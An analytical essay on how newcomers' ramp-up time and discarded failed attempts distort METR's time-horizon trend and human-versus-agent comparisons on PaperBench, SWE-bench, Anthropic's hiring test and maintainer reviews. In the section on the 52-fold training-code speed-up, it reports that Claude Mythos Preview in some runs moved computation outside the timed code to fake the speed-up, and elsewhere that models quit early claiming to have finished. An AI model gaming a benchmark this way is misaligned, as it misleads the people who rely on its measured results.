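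Ramp-up could account for some of the change, but it doesn't explain the threefold growth in earlier years. True growth of tenfold a year would look like threefold when the measured horizon is about twice c. Horizons in late 2023 were under ten minutes, so a c of four or five minutes would be enough, and people could easily spend that long reading instructions. But the threefold trend goes back to 2019, when horizons were a matter of seconds, and METR measured those on a separate suite of 66 single-step tasks with almost no overhead. Its own staff did these tasks in a web app, and the clock started only after they had read the general instructions. The shape of the trend is also in some doubt. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's data, and exponential and faster-than-exponential growth fitted equally well.

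### How large is c on METR's own tasks?

Ramp-up time must be far below 80 minutes on many of the tasks in METR's suite. Some, such as fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, have measured lengths of less than ten minutes, which would be impossible if everyone spent 80 minutes getting started.

The 80% time horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds four times out of five, provides another check. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For o3, a later OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, that implies an 80% horizon of roughly 18 to 28 minutes. But if c were 80 minutes for every task, no horizon could be shorter than 80 minutes. One would expect a much smaller c on low-context tasks, at least on the short ones. Longer tasks probably come with more material to read, in which case c grows with w and the true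 relationship is somewhere between the two models.

Even a few minutes of ramp-up time matter when a trend is measured over a short period. On METR's tasks, the horizon grew from 8.6 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 (GPT-4 1106) to 39.2 minutes for o1, which is 2.2 doublings. Subtracting five minutes from both gives 3.6 and 34.2 minutes, or 3.3 doublings, so the doubling time would be a third shorter. Over the whole period since 2019, the same correction hardly matters, because horizons grew more than 3,000-fold between GPT-2 and o3. METR similarly argues that errors that vary with task length should barely affect the long-run doubling time, because its tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length.

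In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log t in the formula with a flexible curve, which let them test whether difficulty for AI models rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Plotted against that logarithm, the curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks throughout that range are about equally hard for AI models, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

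Nguyen and Fithian do not propose a cause for the flat stretch. Ramp-up could explain it if short tasks differed mainly in how long people took to get started. One task might need two minutes of reading and three of work, and another 20 minutes of reading and the same three of work. That fits METR's recordings of short tasks, in which the share of time spent on instructions varied widely. A fixed c would produce the opposite pattern. If everyone spent two minutes getting started, a task that took just over two minutes would involve almost no work and a 30-minute task would involve 28 minutes of work, so difficulty should rise steeply between them. Random variation between baseliners could also flatten the curve, so the flat stretch is weak evidence about ramp-up.

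The flat stretch mainly affects the horizons of AI models from the GPT-4 period. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI model's ability on a scale that does not use minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's trend may therefore track growing ability well even where its conversion into human minutes is doubtful.

### A steeper trend on SWE-bench Verified

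If a fixed ramp-up time hides some of the growth in horizons, they should grow faster when the task times come from people who know the code. Kwa and colleagues came close to testing this when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, whose annotators estimated times for an engineer with a few hours' experience of the codebase. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

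The last column of the table adds 13 minutes to each SWE-bench horizon, as a rough way of converting it into newcomer time.

| AI model | Horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) | SWE-bench horizon plus 13 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 19.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.2 | 5.9 | 18.9 |
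| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29.0 | 16.9 | 29.9 |
| o1 | 39.2 | 51.2 | 64.2 |

For the two weakest AI models, the horizon on METR's tasks is more than seven times as long as on SWE-bench. The gap shrinks for stronger models, and o1's horizon is longer on SWE-bench. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the annotators underestimated how long contractors take on the easiest issues, which would make weak AI models look weaker than they are and the SWE-bench trend too steep.

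A fixed ramp-up time could explain the difference in growth. Between GPT-4 1106 and o1, the time horizon grew 43-fold on SWE-bench and 4.6-fold on METR's tasks. Adding 13 minutes to both SWE-bench horizons reduces the SWE-bench growth to 4.5-fold. Thirteen minutes is plausible, since METR's baseliners took about 29 minutes longer than the estimates on short issues and about 12 minutes longer on long ones.

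But the 13 minutes were chosen to make the two trends agree, and with only six AI models, adjusting one number can greatly improve the fit. Adding a fixed amount also can't explain why o1 did better on SWE-bench than on METR's tasks, because any ramp-up in METR's times should have made o1's horizon on those tasks longer. Perhaps the SWE-bench issues are easier for agents in some other way. They come from well-known public projects, and newer AI models may have seen more of that code in training. Another difference is that the SWE-bench results come from the benchmark's public records, whereas METR ran the agents on its own tasks.

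The steepness also depends heavily on the two weakest AI models. METR rated even the easiest group of SWE-bench issues at 3.9 minutes, so their horizons of 0.8 and 1.2 minutes are shorter than any task in the set. These horizons come from extending the fitted curve past the data, and a slightly different curve could change them a lot.

It also isn't clear which of the two trends is distorted. If the annotators were right about engineers who know the code, 70 days is a fair estimate of the doubling time for near-insider work, and METR's 143 days is too long because newcomers did the baselines. If the annotators were too optimistic about small fixes, the 70 days is an artefact. Both could be partly true, and METR can't separate them because it checked the estimates only with newcomers. Timing a few of the projects' own maintainers on the easy issues would help.

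### People who never finish

METR also drops failed attempts, which biases the recorded length in the other direction by excluding baseliners who never get up to speed.

Suppose four newcomers attempt a task that takes an insider an hour. Three need 30, 60 and 120 minutes to ramp up, and they finish after 90, 120 and 180 minutes. The fourth never makes sense of the code and gives up after four hours. The geometric mean of the three successes is 125 minutes. Counting the fourth attempt as a success at four hours would raise the mean to 147 minutes, and she would have needed longer than that. Dropping her attempt therefore underestimates how long the task takes newcomers in general, though the estimate is still about twice the insider's time.

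Kwa and colleagues left failures out partly because measuring how the success rate on each task rises with time would have taken far more baselines. Many failures were also poor evidence of how long the work takes, because people seemed to fail for reasons that do not apply to AI models, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of the right expertise. The pay scheme encouraged some of these failures, since a baseliner who was stuck could expect to earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to another task.

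When a baseliner gives up because she can't find her way around the code, discarding her attempt removes one of the slowest ramp-ups from the data. Kwa and colleagues expect this bias to be worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded.

The limit on paid time makes successful attempts understate ramp-up time even more. METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task. If people stop when the pay stops, only someone who ramps up within an hour can finish a task that takes an insider seven hours. The average ramp-up among successful attempts at that task will then be at most an hour, no matter how long most newcomers would need.

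One remedy is survival analysis, which would treat a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than six hours. METR says that this would increase its measured task lengths, but it has not adopted the method because it would also count people who failed for irrelevant reasons. Recordings might help, if reviewers could use them to distinguish baseliners who struggled to understand the code from those who lost interest.

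Another option is to compare agents with the baseliners' success rates as well as their times. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the baseliners in the same way as for agents and got about an hour and a half, although people paid for up to eight hours should have a horizon near eight. They consider the result artificially low because of the incentives. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that even this imperfect comparison is better than holding agents to a fixed 50% success rate on tasks where people often fail too, and uses it to estimate that agents will reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026–2027, with substantial uncertainty. But newcomers who fail because they never learned the codebase lower the human success rate, which makes it easier for agents to match. Ramp-up time would therefore affect this comparison too, this time in the agents' favour.

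### Which way the errors point

Whether METR's task length is too long or too short depends on whom it is meant to describe. It is probably too short for newcomers in general, because it leaves out those who never finished. For insiders, it is probably too long on short tasks that need some context, where ramp-up can take several times as long as the work itself. Excluding failed attempts can't offset this unless the people who succeeded were faster than insiders, through unusual skill or a lucky guess. On long tasks, the estimate for insiders could be too long or too short, because ramp-up adds proportionally little and a larger share of baseliners drop out.

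Ramp-up time and dropped failures bias the level of the time horizon in opposite directions, but both make its growth look slower than it is. Ramp-up lengthens the measured times of short tasks the most in proportion, and dropping failures shortens those of long tasks the most. Both narrow the measured gap between short and long tasks, so an agent that moves from short tasks to long ones appears to have improved less than it has. Kwa and colleagues say that dropping failures may lead them to underestimate the pace of improvement.

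For the longest tasks, METR's method of determining task length may reverse this. Most of these tasks have estimated times, which are less reliable than baselines. METR found that 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones tend to be overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than they look. To estimate the size of this effect, METR added noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. The correction reduced Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. For the most capable AI models, METR suggests a reduction of around 30% but can't rule out anything from none to 60%.

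An error of that size would outweigh a fixed 80-minute ramp-up on a 12-hour task, and it would make recent growth look too fast. Estimated times may also leave out ramp-up, because the researcher making the estimate may have pictured someone who already knew the task. METR credits its staff member Tom Cunningham with pointing out that a systematic error in the long tasks could lead it to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025. For horizons of up to an hour or two, ramp-up and dropped failures have therefore more likely hidden some growth than exaggerated it, but for horizons of many hours, the direction of the error is unknown.

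## Do agents have an unfair advantage when time is short?

Ramp-up takes a larger share of a shorter time budget, so if it distorts comparisons between agents and people, the distortion should be worst in the first few hours. Agents of 2024 and early 2025 did look best in those hours, starting ahead of human experts and falling behind later. The crossover point is the time budget beyond which humans outscore an agent that led them earlier. PaperBench, from April 2025, contains a well-documented example of this crossover.

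### PhDs against o1

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in ML or were studying for one, and who had passed a CV screen and a technical test. The participants made three independent attempts at replicating each of four papers, and were assigned the papers they felt most confident about replicating. Since eight people made twelve attempts, some must have taken on a second paper, already knowing the rules. Participants worked part-time for up to four weeks. After the first week, the researchers compared the three attempts at each paper and let only the best one continue.

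The hours came from timesheets and included time when a participant's machine ran experiments unattended, so an eight-hour training run left overnight used up eight hours. Participants could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

OpenAI's o1 made three 36-hour attempts at each of the same papers, and the researchers graded copies of its work from hours 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36. It led the humans at first, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour. The humans started slowly and overtook it after 24 hours. The human attempt at one paper ended after 24 hours, so the final comparison covers only the other three. On those, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, and o1 scored 26.6%. More time would hardly have helped o1, which averaged 24.4% over all 20 papers in the benchmark with a 12-hour limit and 26.0% with 36 hours.

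For each paper, the human curve follows whichever of three people was ahead after a week. One of the other two may have been faster in the first few hours. The o1 curve shows the average of three runs. Comparing the best person with the average run favours the humans later on, but not necessarily at the start.

Most of o1's score came from writing code. PaperBench gives credit for three kinds of requirement: correct code, code that runs, and results that match the paper's. The best human attempts met 72.4% of the first kind, 20.4% of the second and 8.9% of the third. With 36 hours, o1 met 42.4%, 7.4% and 1.4%, though o1's averages seem to cover all 20 papers, so the comparison is rough. With 12 hours, o1 matched no results. The agents' reproduction scripts ran for only 5.5 minutes on average, although the researchers allowed 12 hours. If PaperBench had counted only matching results, o1 would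 probably have had little or no early lead.

Starace and colleagues say their finding is consistent with earlier results from RE-Bench. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research agents, also reports that agents of this period beat experts on AI research tasks under short time limits but lost to them under long ones.

### Possible causes of the early lead

Human scores rose slowly at first, and Starace and colleagues suggest this may be because people were digesting the paper. They think o1 was good at writing a lot of code quickly but poor at working out how to improve it.

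At least four things could put an agent ahead early on. It reads faster than a person, writes code faster, and has learned a great deal from its training data about public libraries, standard methods and perhaps the papers themselves. The person also has to ramp up, which in PaperBench means learning the paper, the submission rules and the machine. These causes overlap, because a fast reader also ramps up quickly, but they have different remedies. For example, giving participants an untimed day with the paper would remove most of the ramp-up but wouldn't help them write code faster.

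The published curves can't separate these causes because they show only scores and hours. A participant who has 10% after eight hours may have read for six hours and then written code quickly, or started coding at once and worked slowly. More frequent grading would help distinguish these cases, but even a long stretch at zero would be ambiguous. She might have spent it reading, or writing data-loading code that met few of the requirements until the rest of the program existed.

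A hiring test at Anthropic gives a better idea of how long people take to get started. Candidates have two hours to make a program for a simulated AI chip run in as few clock cycles as possible. More than 1,000 people have taken the test. Hume, who designed it, says in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that candidates typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem before they start optimising. An agent that takes in the same material within minutes therefore has almost twice as much time to optimise.

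That extra time probably doesn't explain the whole gap. An earlier version of the test allowed four hours, and Claude Opus 4 still found a better solution than almost all the candidates. If they also needed about an hour to understand the problem, they had three hours left for optimising it, and most of them lost anyway. (The earlier version did include a bug that candidates had to find first, so getting started may have taken longer.)

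Hume also describes two attempts to replace the test, which are relevant to the role of training data. He based the first on a problem he had solved at work, rearranging data in a chip's memory without causing the conflicts that slow down access. Claude Opus 4.5 solved it when given a larger thinking budget. Hume had solved it from first principles, but he notes that engineers on many platforms have struggled with this kind of problem, so Claude had a lot of training data to draw on. For the second attempt, he wrote puzzles in a tiny and very unusual programming language. Claude failed the first puzzle he tried, and Hume's colleagues did better than Claude on the puzzles even though they knew them less well than he did.

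Reading and typing speed alone were evidently not enough to solve the puzzles. But these puzzles involve little reading or code, so the change also reduced the agent's other advantages. Hume was also looking for a task that Claude would fail, and anyone who tries enough tasks will eventually find one.

*1GC-7RC* (2026) tested agents on seven ML tasks with budgets of 40 to 120 minutes. The agents often did better on tasks that are common in training data, such as classifying texts or images, than on rarer ones such as learning from graphs. They also didn't have time to do enough of both reading the code and launching training runs, so they had to choose between them. This means agents also need time to learn a codebase. They presumably read the code much faster than a person does, but a training run takes just as long for both.

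Knowing a field's common tools is ordinary expertise, whether in a person or an agent. Prior knowledge becomes a problem when a model has memorised the solution to the test. The original code for nearly all the PaperBench papers is online, and Starace and colleagues warn that later models may have learned from it. They thought this unlikely for the models they tested because the papers were recent. Anyone who repeats the comparison with a new model can't rely on that, and the model could have an advantage unrelated to how fast it reads or how long people need to get oriented.

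### How ramp-up moves the crossover point

Because o1's score on PaperBench was nearly flat, each hour the participants spent on ramp-up delayed the crossover point by about an hour. If already knowing the papers would have saved them four hours, the crossover point would have been at about 20 hours instead of about 24. If it would have saved them eight hours, the crossover point would have been at about 16.

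o1 had most of its points after an hour, so ramp-up could explain its whole lead only if it took humans almost all of the first day. Reading one paper, even a difficult one, takes far less time than that, and the set-up instructions do not add 20 hours. Ramp-up can explain part of the lead, but the rest must have other causes, such as slow writing or long training runs that counted towards the human hours.

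The calculation changes if the agent keeps improving. Suppose it gets A points almost immediately and then gains a points per hour, while a person gets nothing for c hours and then gains h points per hour. Their scores are equal at

T = (A + h × c) / (h − a)

Each hour of ramp-up therefore delays the crossover by h/(h − a) hours. If the agent has stopped improving, as with o1, a is 0 and the delay is one hour. If the agent improves half as fast as the person, the delay is two hours, and if it improves nine-tenths as fast, the delay is ten hours. If it improves at least as fast as the person, she never catches up. Real improvement isn't linear, so the formula is only a guide. But it implies that ramp-up delays the crossover more when agents make better use of a long budget.

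Newer agents are better at this than o1 was. On Anthropic's hiring test, Claude Opus 4.5 got its program down to 1,579 clock cycles in two hours and 1,487 in 11.5 hours, with software that let it use much more computing power than usual. But some agents still stop early. In *1GC-7RC*, OpenAI's Codex with GPT 5.5 used only about half its time on average.

The software that turns a model into an agent, known as a scaffold, also affects when a score levels off. In PaperBench's main experiment, most models often quit early, claiming they had finished or hit a problem they couldn't solve. o1 averaged 13.2% in that experiment. Its 24.4% came from a second scaffold, which removed the option of quitting and told the model to work in small steps. The same change lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 21.0% to 16.1%. If Starace and colleagues had compared their participants with o1 in the first scaffold,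 the crossover would almost certainly have come earlier than 24 hours, even though the participants would have known the papers no better.

### Is the advantage unfair?

Learning an unfamiliar codebase quickly is a useful ability, and there is no obvious reason to ignore it. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced a class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic attributes this to how hard people find it to keep so much unfamiliar material in their heads when fixing other people's bugs. On work like this, a person would really have to spend time learning the code, so an evaluator who subtracted that time would understate how much the agent saves.

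But a researcher in the middle of a project already knows the codebase. An agent that narrowly beats newcomers at two hours, half of which they spend reading, could easily lose to her over the same period. The newcomers' result is poor evidence of whether the agent would beat her, because nobody measured how well she does in two hours.

So whether the advantage is unfair depends on the claim. An evaluator can fairly report that an agent did a new, self-contained job faster than skilled outsiders. But if she also claims that the agent would outpace a laboratory's own staff on their current projects, she is mistaking the outsiders' lack of familiarity for skill on the agent's part.

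Hume doubts that AI assistants would solve the problem by helping people get started, at least in two-hour tests. He worries that someone who tried to steer Claude would always be behind, understanding what it had done only afterwards. *AppSci-Bench* is more encouraging for people. Its two participants had about four hours per task and could use Claude Opus 4.8, the same model the agent ran on. On most tasks, the agent scored lower than the better of the two participants. This comparison favors people because it sets the better of two attempts against the agent's average of three runs, but on three tasks the agent did no better than either person. The agent had no general early lead here, even though the participants hadn't written the tasks and had limited time.

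### Newer agents

A later agent has caught up with the best humans at writing code, the part of PaperBench where o1 earned most of its points. *DeepCode* (2025) reports an average score of 75.9 ± 4.5 on the three papers from the human comparison, against 72.4 for the best human attempts. The human score covers only writing code, not running it or matching the papers' results. The difference is smaller than the margin of error, and the AI model that graded PaperBench submissions was least reliable on code, so DeepCode was about level with the best human attempts. The comparison doesn't show whether DeepCode could also keep up with people who spend another day running experiments, something o1 did very badly at.

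On Anthropic's hiring test, humans with enough time could still overtake Claude in January 2026. In an ordinary session, Claude Opus 4.5 took about two hours to match the best two-hour score of any candidate, and that candidate had used Claude 4 heavily. With more computing power, it beat that score. But Hume says the fastest human solution, written with no time limit, was still well ahead of anything Claude had produced. An hour of reading would be negligible for someone with unlimited time. However, the fastest of more than 1,000 candidates is an exceptional engineer, and a typical one might never overtake Claude.

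Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview compares AI models with people under similar time limits. People working in ML for biology had two to three hours to build a model that predicts how well an RNA sequence works, and then to design better sequences. The AI models had two hours of tool use. On both parts, Mythos Preview's average score was higher than those of three-quarters of the people, but not higher than the best of them. The data were unpublished, so the AI could not have seen them in training, and there was little background for anyone to learn. A short time limit therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will beat the best people.

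Other comparisons give people much more time. In the six-day study in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 started from the same point as two human teams who were preparing conference papers on open problems. The agent did a lot of engineering, but neither of its papers made real progress on the problem, and experts rejected both. This looks like o1's plateau at a higher level, but the study had no hourly scores, so it can't show whether the agent was ever ahead.

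In another long comparison, however, agents did better than humans. Anthropic had agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. It scored each side on how much it recovered of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97%.

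Ramp-up alone seems very unlikely to explain that difference. If the researchers otherwise progressed at a steady rate, they would have had to spend about three-quarters of their week getting started. But the agents worked for a total of 800 hours. If the researchers each worked a 40-hour week, they had 80 hours between them and recovered more per hour than the agents did. Progress probably gets harder near the top of the scale, so the hourly rates aren't strictly comparable. The agents clearly led in calendar time, but it is uncertain whether they led per hour worked. Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and the scoring, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

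Comparisons with the best published results avoid the problem of newcomers, because those results come from people who had as long as they needed. In *When AI Designs AI* (2026), 10 of 72 combinations of agent and set-up reached or beat the best human result, on three of six tasks. *ResearchGym* (2026), in which agents start from a real research codebase, found that an agent could occasionally beat the published state of the art, but its typical runs were much worse. On one task, three runs averaged about 31 points, while the best scored 80. A researcher who can run an agent several times and recognise the best run may therefore see no crossover where someone who relies on a single run would see one.

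These results suggest that the crossover has moved to longer time budgets on tasks where an agent can quickly measure its own progress, and may have disappeared on some of them. On open research problems the crossover is harder to locate, but people with enough time were still ahead in the six-day study. No comparison with 2026 agents has a human curve as detailed as PaperBench's, so these results compare people and agents at only one or two points in time.

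### Could ramp-up explain a 52-fold speed-up?

Anthropic's training-code task has one of the largest gaps between human and agent. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold. The system card compares three models on this task and two others, which are speeding up a kernel (a small routine that runs on an AI chip) and writing a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a machine).

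| Task | Human equivalent | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code, average speed-up | 4× in 4–8 hours | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× |
| Kernel, best speed-up | 4× in 1 hour, 200× in 8 hours, 300× in 40 hours | 252× | 190× (427× with an experimental scaffold) | 399× |
| Compiler, share of complex tests passed | 90% in 40 hours | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

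A 4-fold speed-up is two doublings, and a 52-fold one is about 5.7. If a newcomer who reaches 4-fold in four to eight hours spends half that time learning the code and then doubles its speed at a steady rate, an insider could manage four doublings in the same time, or 16-fold. That is about what Opus 4.5 achieved and less than a third of Mythos Preview's result. For the insider to reach 52-fold, the newcomer would have to spend about 65% of her time learning the code, or more than five hours out of eight.

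That is a lot for code that trains one small model, and the assumption of steady doublings is already generous because improvements can get harder to find. On the kernel task, Anthropic estimates that a person goes from 4-fold to 200-fold in seven hours but needs another 32 hours to reach 300-fold. If the training code also gets harder to improve, the insider would fall further short of 52-fold.

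The kernel figures also show that a large difference in speed-up can correspond to a modest difference in time. At a steady rate between the first hour and the eighth, someone would get from 4-fold to 52-fold in about four and a half hours. If progress on the training code were similarly fast just beyond 4-fold, five hours of ramp-up could explain most of the gap. Anthropic warns against reading much into the absolute figure, because it depends on how much the starting code can be improved. It considers comparisons between models, and with a person on the same task, more informative.

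Ramp-up can't explain the rise from Claude Opus 4's 3-fold to Mythos Preview's 52-fold, since both models were given the same test. But it could easily have affected the comparison with people in May 2025, when Anthropic tested Opus 4 and the human result was only a third higher. If a newcomer lost a quarter of her time to ramp-up, an insider would have reached about 6-fold, twice Opus 4's result. By April 2026, the same correction made little difference.

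Some of the gap might have come from cheating. In some runs, Mythos Preview moved the computation out of the timed part of the program, which then only had to look up the answer. Anthropic excluded runs that its checks flagged and had people review the highest-scoring runs. Unless those checks missed many cases, the 52-fold average reflects real speed-ups.

The human side of the comparison is much less certain. *When AI builds itself* gives a single human result and doesn't say whether the person had seen the code before, how far they would have got in another eight hours, or how long Claude took. If an engineer who maintains the training code worked on it for eight hours and was scored every hour, the results would show how much of the gap comes from ramp-up. A result near 6-fold would rule out ramp-up as the main cause, while one near 50-fold would mean that Anthropic's comparison had mostly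 measured how long it takes to read someone else's code.

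## Do agents lack the project's context too?

An agent that opens a repository for the first time is also a newcomer. It may read the code faster than a person, but it has no memory of the project's past bugs, and it can find the team's plans only if someone has written them down where it looks. Kwa and colleagues also had three AI models attempt METR's internal issues, on which the baseliners lost more than an hour each, so the results give some idea of how much the missing context matters.

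### The internal issues again

The models were GPT-4o, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. All three date from 2024, so the results are not a guide to current agents. The maintainers graded the models' work on the same 0-to-1 scale they used for the baseliners.

| Issue | Maintainer's time | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |
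| 9, first job | 235 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, second job | 5 min | 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 20 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 min | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

These are averages over five or six attempts, except on issue 11, the request for comments in ten files, where each model made between 8 and 12. No agent fully succeeded at that issue in about 30 attempts. GPT-4o averaged 0.02 on it because one of its 12 attempts scored 0.25 and the rest scored zero.

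The agents did better when the problem was visible in the issue itself. Kwa and colleagues mention that the agents could reliably add a missing folder-creation step to the data pipeline. This was probably issue 1, whose error message included the path that the program couldn't find.

METR's formula, simplified to h/(h + t), can show whether the maintainers' or the baseliners' times better describe how hard the issues were for agents. The table averages the predicted success rates over the four issues that have times from both groups.

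| AI model | Predicted from maintainers' times | Predicted from baseliners' times | Actual average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 10% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 79% | 25% | 36% |
| o1 | 83% | 31% | 43% |

The baseliners' times fit the agents' scores much better than the maintainers' times do, and Kwa and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing the scores with success rates on METR's other tasks. If unfamiliarity had not hindered the agents, the maintainers' times should have fit better.

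The match is good only on average, though. o1 scored at least 0.85 on two issues that took baseliners more than an hour and zero on the other two. With only four issues, one more easy or hard issue would have changed the averages a lot.

The baseliners often struggled because they didn't know the tools. The agents knew the tools but had trouble with what Kwa and colleagues call the larger context of a real codebase. That could mean the agent needed something that wasn't in the repository, such as what kind of comments the maintainers wanted, or that the information was spread over files the agent never opened.

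o1's failures on METR's other tasks make the second explanation plausible. Kwa and colleagues went through 32 of them and classed half as giving up too early, often because the model submitted an answer before looking at all the code it needed. An agent with this habit would do badly on a ten-file job even if the maintainers had written down all their preferences.

### Albanie's argument

In a forum comment on the METR paper, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie argued that agents would soon get the missing information and that their time horizons would then rise sharply.

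Albanie starts from the claim that onboarding helps people a great deal on high-context tasks, perhaps by a factor of about ten, judging by METR's internal issues. AI models can take in information much faster than people, but agents don't get the information that staff get when they join a project. His examples include chat threads with other developers, plans and priorities, emails, transcripts of conversations, and terminal histories from earlier work on the same server. He calls this unused information the "context overhang".

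He expects agents to gain at least most of what people gain from onboarding once companies supply the project's context. He adds that many long, economically valuable tasks are high-context, whereas METR fitted its trend to low-context tasks. The trend should therefore prove too conservative as tasks get longer, if they remain representative of real work. He predicted a sharp rise at first and smoother growth later, because each additional batch of information would add less.

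The tenfold figure is the weakest number in Albanie's argument, because it comes from four short jobs and the argument needs a large gain on long ones. If newcomers instead lose a fixed 80 minutes on each job, however long, onboarding would cut their time on a job that takes an insider eight hours by about a seventh. Longer jobs probably require more background, so the true gain may be larger, but nobody has measured it. Albanie notes that METR's staff may also be faster because METR selected them for this kind of work.

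Albanie's claim that agents didn't get the information is better supported. METR's basic scaffold let a model run Python and Bash commands in the task environment, but it did not include anyone's emails. Albanie thinks companies have held back such material because it is in formats made for people and because sharing it creates security risks. He expects the economic benefits to overcome both obstacles.

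Kwa and colleagues describe another way for agents to get context. An agent that could work on month-long tasks, about as long as a new hire needs to become useful, might learn a project as an employee does, without anyone preparing the material. Albanie expects the opposite order, in which agents get context first and their horizons grow as a result.

His conclusion also depends on whose time sets the length of the task. Suppose an insider needs 2 hours for a job and a newcomer needs 20, and an agent can do it once it has the project's documents. If newcomers supply the human time, the agent has completed a 20-hour task. If insiders do, it has completed a 2-hour task. Part of the predicted jump would then come from comparing a well-briefed agent with a person who had no briefing. (Which of the two is the right comparison is a separate question.)

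Albanie was right about the direction, as horizons soon rose faster than the long-run trend. METR's figure for o3 was nearly three times its figure for o1, and a prediction market on the next doubling time, linked alongside Albanie's comment, resolved to YES based on the o3 results. But METR tested o3 on its usual low-context tasks, so project chats and plans can't explain the rise, and the reason was apparently different from the one he gave.

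Later evidence bears most directly on his remaining claim, that agents will benefit from the information once they have it.

### When the project's context is public

Large open-source projects discuss their work in public, so an agent can in principle read most of what a maintainer has read. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* reported how Claude 3.7 Sonnet did on 18 issues from two such projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool hypothesis. Human maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. METR set up a working environment for each issue, read all the descriptions and concluded that none of the issues required private knowledge.

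The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand and judged that none was good enough to merge.

| Problem | Share of the 4 that passed the tests | Share of the 11 that failed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
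| Other poor code quality | 50% | 64% |

Most of these categories concern the project's standards. These count as context in Kwa and colleagues' sense, because a newcomer wouldn't know exactly how stdlib-js wants its functions documented. But the agent could search the repository, which contains thousands of lines of documented code to copy from, and it didn't apply the standards.

The same figures put a limit on how much better knowledge of the standards would have helped. The main function was wrong in all 11 solutions that failed the tests and in one of the 4 that passed. Perfect documentation and formatting would therefore have rescued at most 3 of the 15. METR estimated that the solutions that passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time that the original maintainers had spent. (The estimate is rough, and METR's reviewers were not the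 projects' maintainers.)

On the code itself, the agent did about as well as the maintainers' times would predict, unlike the 2024 models on METR's internal issues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon is about an hour, so the formula above gives a success rate of about 43% for a 1.3-hour job, close to the observed 38%. If newcomers needed ten times as long as maintainers, the predicted rate would be 7%, well below METR's confidence interval of 19–57%. If they instead needed a fixed 80 minutes of ramp-up, it would be about 28%, which is within the interval and so can't be ruled out.

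Good documentation may explain the contrast, since the internal issues were terse notes among colleagues. The open-source issues were also longer, so a fixed loss would matter less.

A larger METR study followed in March 2026. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers decided whether to accept each one without knowing whether a person or an AI model had written it. Of the pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's automated tests. METR included the 31 that had failed to check whether the tests rejected good work, and found that they seldom did.

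The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, so that 100% means the maintainers accepted the agents' solutions as often as the merged human ones. After this correction, the agents' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their score on the automated tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed.

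METR sorted the rejections into poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to solve the problem. Ignorance of the project could lead to any of these, but so could other failings. A model may break another part of the program because it doesn't know that part depends on the code it changed, or because it made a careless error in code it had read. Poor code quality includes both breaches of the repository's own conventions and verbose code that any reviewer would dislike. So the 24 points are at most a loose upper limit on how much missing knowledge of the projects' standards hurt these agents, and they exclude any test failures it contributed to.

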